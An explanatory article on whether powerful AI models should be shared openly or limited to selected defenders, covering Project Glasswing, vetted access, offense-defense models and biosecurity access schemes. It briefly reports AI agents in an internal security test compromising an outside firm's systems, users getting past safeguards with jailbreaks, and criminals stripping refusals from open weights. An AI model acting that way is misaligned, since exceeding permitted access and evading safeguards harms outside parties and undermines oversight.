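# Open or restricted access to powerful AI: the arguments for sharing widely and for limiting access to selected parties

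## What does it mean to open or restrict access to a powerful AI model?

Access to an AI model is the ability to use it with the permission of whoever controls it. At first, the company that trained the model controls it, because the finished model, a very large file of numbers called weights, exists only on the company's own computers. The company may keep the model for its own staff, give a few outside organisations access, sell access to the public, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Access is restricted when only chosen parties may use the model, regardless of who chooses them.

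The question matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. For several years the leading American developers, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), usually sold each new frontier model to any customer after testing it. In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. OpenAI set its own limits the same month, and by late June US officials had a say in who could use both companies' newest models.

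Supporters of restriction argue that it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. Opponents reply that most defenders are outside the chosen group, and that a few executives and officials decide who gets access, with nobody else able to check their decision. Much of this argument depends on how people find and fix software flaws.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

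OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for strong security, and organisations use it to run firewalls. For 27 years its code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. This one let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Mythos Preview found it in the weeks before 7 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Until then it was a zero-day, meaning that the software's developers did not know about it and so had had no days to fix it.

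An attacker who found such a flaw would keep quiet and write an exploit, code or a series of steps that turns the flaw into a working attack. Anthropic instead reported it to the people who maintain OpenBSD, and they produced a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. For other flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can work back from the string to the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the hash.

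A patch protects users only once it is installed, and each organisation has to install it on its own machines. Publishing a patch may even raise the danger for a while, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. AI has made the period before installation more dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, into a working exploit, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A hospital that installs updates once a month would be exposed for far longer than that.

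Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likened advanced models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have civilian and military uses and are therefore covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports. AI models pose a further difficulty because a defender and an attacker may type the same request to list a program's weaknesses, and no one can tell from the wording alone which of them is asking. The argument for restriction therefore relies on giving defenders a head start, a period when they have the capability and attackers do not.

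Developers also rely on safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards for Fable 5, a model the company put on general sale in June. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each exchange as it happens. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which might be defensive. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless too. A wider margin stops more attackers but also frustrates more programmers. When the classifiers block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

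OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause an answer partway through while a larger model reviews the whole conversation. Reviewers can also look across a customer's conversations, because someone who persistently tries to cause harm may look like an ordinary security researcher in any single one. Users still sometimes get past safeguards with unusual prompts, called jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to build a model that resists all of them.

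### The steps from closed to open

Between a model that nobody outside the company can touch and a model that anybody can download there are several intermediate steps.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still see or switch off | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | All use | Yes |
| Named partners | Organisations on a list that the developer or a government draws up | Use through its servers; it can end a partner's access | Yes, though partners keep what they have learned |
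| Vetted access | Anyone who applies and passes a check of identity and purpose | Most use, with gaps on other companies' platforms; it can close an account | Yes, one account at a time or for everyone |
| General release | Any customer, with safeguards on | Use through its servers; it can block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model | Yes, at a cost to everyone who relies on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing, once someone has a copy | No |

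Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model at the time, it had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI also isolated the model more strictly and monitored everything it did. Such precautions matter because switching off an unreleased model, which a developer can always do, does not undo what the model has already done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents running one of the company's internal security tests compromised the systems of an outside firm, Hugging Face.

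Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, is an example of access limited to named partners. The announcement listed eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to over 40 more that build or maintain critical software. Organisations chosen for early access to a model are usually called trusted partners. They used the model through Anthropic's own service or those of three cloud companies and did not receive the weights, so Anthropic could end their access at any time.

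Under vetted access, outsiders can apply to use a model. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand its vetted-access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse security work less often. In November, the company introduced a successor in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describing it as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes.

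How much a developer sees at this step depends on the contract. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no record of their requests, and others reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI warned that it might limit its more permissive models in both situations, because it would know less about the user and the purpose. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos model use for 30 days. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Anthropic's plan for a system that would run the safety checks on data stored with the customer, so Anthropic would not need to hold the records.

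General release makes a model available to any customer, usually through the developer's servers and with safeguards on. The developer can reverse such a release. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers to comply with a government directive it received on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run it on their own machines and change it, for instance by training away its refusals. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that the developer then can't enforce safeguards, update the copies or prevent harmful uses. They give examples of harm and benefit. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and deceptive emails, on the open model GPT-J. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 did as well as leading proprietary systems at proposing diagnoses for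 complex hospital cases, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data elsewhere.

Nobel and colleagues would object to placing AI systems on a single scale from closed to open. They divide a system into eight components, including computing hardware, training data, source code and weights, and argue that each can be more or less open than the rest. A company may publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret. This is a good objection when the subject is scientific scrutiny or competition. For the misuse of a finished model, the weights matter most, because the developer loses control of the model once other people have them.

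### Who, when, how much, and by whose rules

"Restricted" can refer to any of four decisions that people often confuse: who gets access, when they get it, how much of the capability they get, and whose rules govern access.

Limiting a model to selected users can exclude everyone else or only delay their access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June, it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Associated Press reported that there were roughly 20 and that OpenAI did not name them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said from the start that it planned to sell the same models generally, so everyone else faced a delay of some weeks. Anthropic, by contrast, did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

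Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government early access to certain models. O'Brien described this access as lasting up to 30 days before public release, but in the text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners". The public might have to wait much longer, because the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

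Access can also differ in how much capability customers get from the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic presented on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), are the same underlying model. Fable is available to any user and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Outside those subjects, the safeguards appear to reduce capability only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. These are the company's own figures, and the safeguards would affect a security engineer far more than this small difference in scores.

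OpenAI similarly divided access to Astra in September. It sold the model widely but at first let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced security work. The company acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

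Access also depends on whose rules apply and whether outsiders can read them. Whether the rules are public is a separate matter from how many people can use the model. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, which is about as broad as access through a company's servers can be. Yet officials ended that access under a standard they had not published, in a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of their concern. Few people could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, but OpenAI had said publicly that it would decide who got access by identity checks and objective criteria, and a security firm could find out how to apply. A government or company could therefore broaden access without making the rules clearer, or the reverse.

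Executive Order 14409 adds the category of "covered frontier model," a model whose cyber capability passes a threshold that agencies set through a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define the term. The order also does not define "trusted partners."

### Earlier debates, 2019 to 2024

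Developers had withheld models before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in plausible prose, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full version to mass-produce false news, spam and impersonations, though some researchers thought it had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it and others studied the effects, and published the full weights in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published their own model of the same size. Staged release only delayed access, since everyone was eventually to get the full model.

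OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private. From 2020 it let customers use the model by sending requests to its servers. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named this kind of arrangement in a 2022 paper, *Structured access*. He proposed that developers let people use a model but limit both what they can do with it and what they can learn about its inner workings, since that knowledge might let them copy or alter it. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while still allowing safe uses. Named partners, vetted access and general release through a company's servers are all forms of structured access.

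Meta took the other side. In February 2023 it shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That July it published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. Supporters of open weights stressed outside scrutiny, competition and the freedom to run a model privately. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI replied in 2023 that for some highly capable models the risks might outweigh these benefits, and that developers could get many of the benefits by other means. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* for judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026, when it said that other public models could find the flaws that had led to the withdrawal of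 Fable 5.

A California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties after release that the developer of an open frontier model could not fulfil, as Nobel and colleagues explain. The governor vetoed it in 2024. That same year, a federal report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for the time being.

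### Main events of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and shares Claude Mythos Preview with selected organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register prints on 5 June |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, to comply with a US export-control directive |
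| 26 June | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 for users worldwide; a set of US organisations has Mythos 5 back after government approval on 26 June |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary federal framework under the order, as dated by the Congressional Research Service; the government has not published the framework |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities will go to testers first; general release follows on 3 September |
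| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks |

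## Why would giving a few defenders access first make everyone safer?

The argument for letting selected defenders use a model first rests on five claims. The model's abilities help attackers as well as defenders. Attackers do not have those abilities yet, but soon will. Safeguards are still too weak for the developer to sell the model to everyone. Repairs that those defenders make in the meantime protect everyone who uses the software. A developer can widen access later, but can never take back a model's weights once it has published them. Anthropic made most of these claims in April and May 2026, when it explained why it was withholding Mythos Preview.

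### The argument, claim by claim

By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Knowing about such flaws helps criminals exploit them as much as it helps maintainers fix them. One flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to read and write video, had gone undetected for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

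The company worried more about what the model could do after finding a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a primary reason for the limited rollout was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding and exploiting flaws as separate abilities and points out that an attacker needs both. A defender can often repair a flaw without exploiting it, although a working exploit helps show which repairs are urgent.

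Anthropic expected these abilities to spread before long, perhaps to developers who would not take the same care. A head start makes sense when attackers will catch up eventually, but not before defenders have had time to repair a good deal of software. If attackers had already caught up, restriction would only hold defenders back, and if they were never going to, there would be little hurry to equip defenders.

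The claim that safeguards are too weak can go out of date quickly. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and possibly causing severe harm. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. But Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, went on general sale 18 days after that statement. A developer that restricts access because its safeguards are weak has to keep checking whether they are still weak.

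The argument for giving a few defenders access first depends on their repairs protecting everyone. Otherwise, restricted access would be little more than a favour to large companies. The wolfSSL library, ready-made code that programmers build into their products, handles encryption on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run, for example, a fake bank website that looked genuine. wolfSSL now has a patch, which protects users who never had access to the model, provided that device makers pass it on and owners install it. Software that an organisation wrote for its own use doesn't benefit in this way unless somebody with the model examines it. Anthropic also found that people could not check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them, which limits what any head start can achieve.

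Starting with a small group keeps choices open. On 6 October Anthropic launched a larger programme with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. If it had published the weights in April, it could not have changed who had the model, whatever it learned afterwards. But waiting can also do permanent damage, because an organisation that suffers a break-in while it waits for access cannot get its customers' data back.

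Anthropic restricted the model because of the hacking ability testers had seen. No rule forced it to do so. According to the model's system card, a long report on its testing, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the decision. Anthropic also judged that the risk of catastrophe from novel biological or chemical weapons would remain low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

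### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

Anthropic's security researchers expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into other software to see what breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, but defenders now run them routinely on important open-source code. Anthropic warned that attackers could gain more in the short term if developers release the models carelessly.

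There is a theoretical reason to expect events in that order. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack, and asked how it changes when both sides put in more effort. One of their models covers the search for zero-days. Suppose a system has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, while the defenders, taken together, find D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defenders have missed it, and the chance of that is (N − D) / N. As long as neither side has found everything, the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is

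A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find two, the attacker can expect to have found 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and compare it to building a wall along a border. Invaders can go around half a wall, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

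When everyone gets a better AI model at once, attackers and defenders both find a larger share of the flaws, which benefits attackers if both shares were low to begin with. A head start raises the defenders' share first. If defenders find and fix eight of ten flaws before the attacker finds five, the attacker can expect only one usable flaw, instead of the 2.5 expected if defenders had fixed five. This example stretches Garfinkel and Dafoe's model somewhat, because they assumed a single round in which both sides spend all their effort.

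They also assumed that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers constantly do, and that the two sides find flaws independently. Attackers and defenders with the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours defenders. It should also make a head start more valuable, since the flaws defenders fix early are then the ones attackers would have found.

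The more flaws there are, the less defenders gain from finding a given number of them. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. The formula supports him when defenders have found only a small share of the flaws. If each side finds ten of 1,000 flaws, fixing the defenders' ten reduces the number the attacker can expect to use from 10 to 9.9. A short head start on a large amount of flawed code would achieve about as little. The argument for restriction holds only if models can search fast enough to cover most of the code that matters, and if there are enough people to fix what they find.

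The risk of a wide release also depends on which attackers it would help. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publishing research most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can use the findings but would not have discovered them on their own. Ready-made attack code widens this zone to include people with very little skill. A model that writes exploits on request would do the same, because it supplies the skill along with the knowledge.

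Publication helps defenders if it leads more people to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and defenders can spread it easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Security researchers therefore tell the software's maker first and the public later, by convention 90 days after the discovery. Giving defenders a head start extends this custom from single flaws to a tool that finds thousands of them.

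During the debate over GPT-2, both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe warned at the time that these ideas might not carry over to AI, because many misuses of AI exploit human habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. No software update will stop people from relying on familiar voices to know whom they are talking to.

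### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model can find 4,000 flaws in important software. Selected defenders with the model fix 50 a week, and all defenders together would fix 200. We measure harm in flaw-weeks, the number of unfixed flaws multiplied by the number of weeks attackers have the model. For example, 100 unfixed flaws and two weeks of attacker access make 200 flaw-weeks.

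If the developer releases the model to everyone immediately, attackers have it from the first day. Defenders need 4,000 ÷ 200 = 20 weeks to fix all the flaws. The number of unfixed flaws falls steadily from 4,000 to zero and averages 2,000, so the harm is 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 flaw-weeks.

Now suppose the selected defenders have the model to themselves for 26 weeks. They fix 50 × 26 = 1,300 flaws, and since no attacker has the model, there is no harm during this time. When the model is then released to everyone, 2,700 flaws remain. All defenders together need another 13.5 weeks to fix them, during which an average of 1,350 remain unfixed. The harm is 1,350 × 13.5 = 18,225 flaw-weeks, less than half as much as before.

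The result reverses if attackers steal the model, or build an equal one, in week 4 while the developer keeps to its 26-week plan. By week 4, the selected defenders have fixed 200 flaws and 3,800 remain. For the next 22 weeks, attackers have a capability that most defenders lack. The number of unfixed flaws falls only to 2,700 in that time, averaging 3,250, which adds 3,250 × 22 = 71,500 flaw-weeks. With the 18,225 from the period after general release, the total is 89,725.

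Restriction does as much harm as immediate release if the leak comes at about week 18.5, roughly 7.5 weeks before the planned release at week 26. If the leak comes x weeks before the planned release, an average of 2,700 + 25x flaws remain unfixed over those x weeks. The two harms are equal when x × (2,700 + 25x) equals 40,000 − 18,225, or 21,775, so x is about 7.5.

| Scenario | Unfixed flaws when attackers get the model | Harm in flaw-weeks |
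|---|---|---|
| Immediate general release | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 26-week head start that holds | 2,700 | 18,225 |
| Leak in week 4, access still restricted until week 26 | 3,800 | 89,725 |
| Leak at about week 18.5, access still restricted until week 26 | About 3,080 | About 40,000 |
| Leak in week 4, general release at once in response | 3,800 | 36,100 |

As the last row shows, most of the harm from an early leak comes from keeping access restricted afterward. A developer that opened access as soon as attackers got the model would do slightly better than if it had never restricted access. But after a leak in week 4, waiting about ten days to open access would erase that advantage, and a developer may well not discover a theft that soon.

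The weakest assumption is that a leak to a few attackers gives every attacker access. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself. If the attackers who get the model in week 4 can do less than about 30% (21,775 ÷ 71,500) of the harm that all attackers could do, the 26-week plan is still better than immediate release. That figure is a share of the harm, not of the attackers, and one capable state might do more harm than thousands of petty criminals. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe caution against thinking only of the most capable wrongdoers, who may not need the help, and restriction can still stop many others.

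Treating all flaws alike probably understates the value of a head start. Defenders who maintain operating systems would presumably begin with the worst flaws in the most widely used code, so their 1,300 repairs could remove much more than a third of the danger. Counting a flaw as fixed once a patch exists overstates the value of a head start, because users are exposed until they install the patch. The fourfold difference in repair speed is also a guess. If a few overworked maintainers do most of the repairs, giving the model to more people may produce more reports but few extra patches, and immediate release would look worse than it does here.

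The calculation also leaves out the harm that waiting does to people who could have used the model for ordinary work and to organisations that attackers break into with older tools. As long as attackers don't get the model during the head start, no head start is too long by this calculation, which is a good reason not to use it to set the length of a real one.

### Choosing which defenders go first

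The result in the example depends on which defenders get access, since some would fix more or guard the model better than others. The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers a method for choosing them. It calls the general strategy differential access, which means shaping access to a model's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The strategy has three approaches, which a developer may combine.

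| Approach | When it fits | Who can use the ability | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, for instance when open models can already do the same | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Early access and financial incentives for firms that build security tools for power companies |
| Manage access | Medium or higher risk | Defenders who pass checks, with more access for the most trusted | Vetted researchers can ask the model for exploits, while filters stop everyone else's requests |
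| Deny by default | The highest risk, such as giving a criminal group the abilities of a state | Very few, in the extreme case only the developer and governments | The owner stages state-level attacks on other organisations' systems to show them their weaknesses, without sharing the model |

Even "deny by default" is meant to help some defenders. The authors worry about an "offensive overhang", in which hostile states build or steal advanced tools while most defenders have nothing comparable. To avoid this, they propose staging attacks as a service. Organisations would have to let the model's owner into sensitive systems, which some may refuse to do.

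To pick an approach, a developer first rates the model. The paper suggests using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which runs from 0 for no security skills to 6 for those of a well-resourced state. The developer rates each type of task separately and goes by the highest score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. This is a rough substitute for measuring risk directly, because safeguards can reduce what users get out of a model and outside programmers can add tools that make it more capable.

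The developer then decides what it wants to achieve and which defenders could help. It judges them by their criticality, which is how much other people depend on them, and their maturity, which covers their own security and their ability to put AI to use. The paper recommends three types of defender:

- **Keystone defenders** score high on both. The paper's examples include Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and CrowdStrike. A year later all of these were launch partners in Project Glasswing, Linux through the foundation that supports it.
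- **Low-maturity critical actors** are vital but poorly equipped to use AI. Many power and water companies run decades-old control systems under strict rules and have few AI specialists. The authors suggest giving access to the firms that supply and monitor their equipment.
- **Force multipliers**, such as independent researchers and universities, are less critical themselves but can find flaws in software that many others use. They are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply.

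Keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors should get access first, followed by force multipliers. Each should get the abilities that suit its work. A model good at finding flaws is most useful to software developers and security researchers, while one good at spotting intruders should go to national response teams and firms that investigate break-ins. A small organisation's sole security administrator would gain more from help with everyday security tools than a specialist at a large company would. Sometimes a narrower model is enough, and a thief could do less harm with it in other fields, such as biology.

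The paper reviews five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure, and in all five the main problem was how people had set up their systems, which the flaw-week calculation misses. In 2021 attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote connection that did not require a second proof of identity. Patches would not have prevented that. A model that checks settings might have, but only if the company, or a firm working for it, had access to one.

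The authors concede that many security researchers value openness and may object to favouring large organisations, which could also raise competition problems. They add that it is hard to say how strict a developer should be without much more work on which AI-enabled attacks are realistic.

### Why the argument fits software better than biology

In biology a head start would achieve much less, because defenders cannot correct the weakness itself. A software flaw is a mistake that one patch can remove from every copy of the program, whereas a virus exploits how the human body works. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. Even when a vaccine is possible, scientists have to develop and test it, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one by one. By comparison, Anthropic says the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found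 took two weeks on average to patch.

Six months of exclusive access to a biological model might give vaccine researchers useful ideas, but it would leave the population about as vulnerable as before, so restriction would have to last for years, or indefinitely. The case for restriction is in one respect stronger than in software, because defenders can do less with what a wide release would give them. But restriction is also harder to maintain, because there is no date by which the dangerous gaps will be closed. A few biological defences can be updated quickly, as software can, such as the programs that companies making DNA to order use to screen requests for dangerous sequences.

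Recent work on biological AI treats managed access as a permanent arrangement. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks access control as the most important layer of protection because it determines whether developers can enforce the others. It also covers a proposal to give privileged access to frontier models for defensive work, which is closer to the idea behind Project Glasswing.

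*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and sorts tools into four levels of risk, drawing on a September 2025 index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1, and anyone may download it. One example at level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on how variants behave. Only identified users with a specific project that needs the model may download it, and they may have to show grant documents or name a colleague who can confirm their plans.

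The rules are looser when the model stays on the developer's own servers. Users of a level 4 tool then need a good reason but not a specific project, and anyone can use a level 2 tool. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting a model this way can widen access, since many biologists have neither the computers nor the programming skill to run a downloaded one. A common worry among the experts they interviewed was that legitimacy checks favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

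These rules come too late for many biological tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so nobody can recall them. In software, defenders could at least respond to an open model by fixing the flaws it finds.

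Checking users is also difficult. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, lists several obstacles: approved users may share their logins, impostors may fake an affiliation, and confirming someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. Few organisations have tried to solve these problems in practice. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, is designing managed access for an AI system meant to speed up pandemic response. It wants to set objective criteria in advance, so that responsible researchers anywhere can get the data and tools they need.

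## Did early access for selected defenders get software fixed?

Project Glasswing is the main test so far of the head-start argument. It got some software fixed, but far less than the number of flaws it found would suggest. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and the maintainers had patched 629 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. There is no public total for the flaws that partners fixed in their own products, and it could well be larger.

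### Who took part and what they received

The first members were about 50 organisations, including cloud providers, security firms, a bank and groups that maintain open-source software. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code, to probe finished programs without reading the source, and to stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It expected partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised to report within 90 days on its own lessons and any fixes it could disclose.

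On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). The new group included organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Cybersecurity Dive reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also recently joined.

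In June, Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches to users, because its first results had shown that finding flaws was no longer the slow part.

### What partners found in their own code

Anthropic reported those results on 22 May. It said that after one month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws in their software that were rated high or critical, the top two of the four severity ratings in common use. Together they had found more than 10,000 such flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

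Cloudflare, whose network helps deliver websites to their visitors, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found its 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox. It had found less than a tenth as many in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole increase.

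Only Mozilla's figure is a count of repairs. The 10,000 and Cloudflare's 2,000 are flaws found, and Anthropic did not say how many of them the partners had fixed. There were some indirect signs of repair: a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, Microsoft expected its patch releases to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This fits the idea that early access leads to fixes where a company owns the code and employs people to repair it, though all the reports come from Anthropic or organisations it works with.

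### What happened to the flaws in open-source code

Someone who finds a flaw in open-source software usually depends on someone else to fix it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws and reported what it found to their maintainers, many of them volunteers.

By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by reproducing the problem and reassessing how bad it was. They found 90.6% were real and confirmed 62.4% as serious. If the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious.

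Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. For 175 of the 530, the severity was only the model's estimate, because some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, also rated serious.

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for flaws of every severity on a dashboard that it updates from time to time. The May column below comes from two outside records of that dashboard, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November column includes flaws found by other Claude models as well as by Mythos Preview.

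| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Real, as a share of those checked | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported roughly 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

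By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. It had sent another 3,225 reports without an outside check. Maintainers already knew about some of the roughly 4,000 confirmed flaws that it hadn't reported. But Anthropic acknowledged that it and its security firms were holding many confirmed flaws that they had lacked the capacity to report. Early access doesn't help the users of the affected software until a maintainer hears about the flaw.

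### What the larger totals measure

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which introduced its three tiers of vetted access on 6 October, reported a far bigger number of flaws. Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own search of open-source code had found 5,500 more between April and October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these had been rated serious so far.

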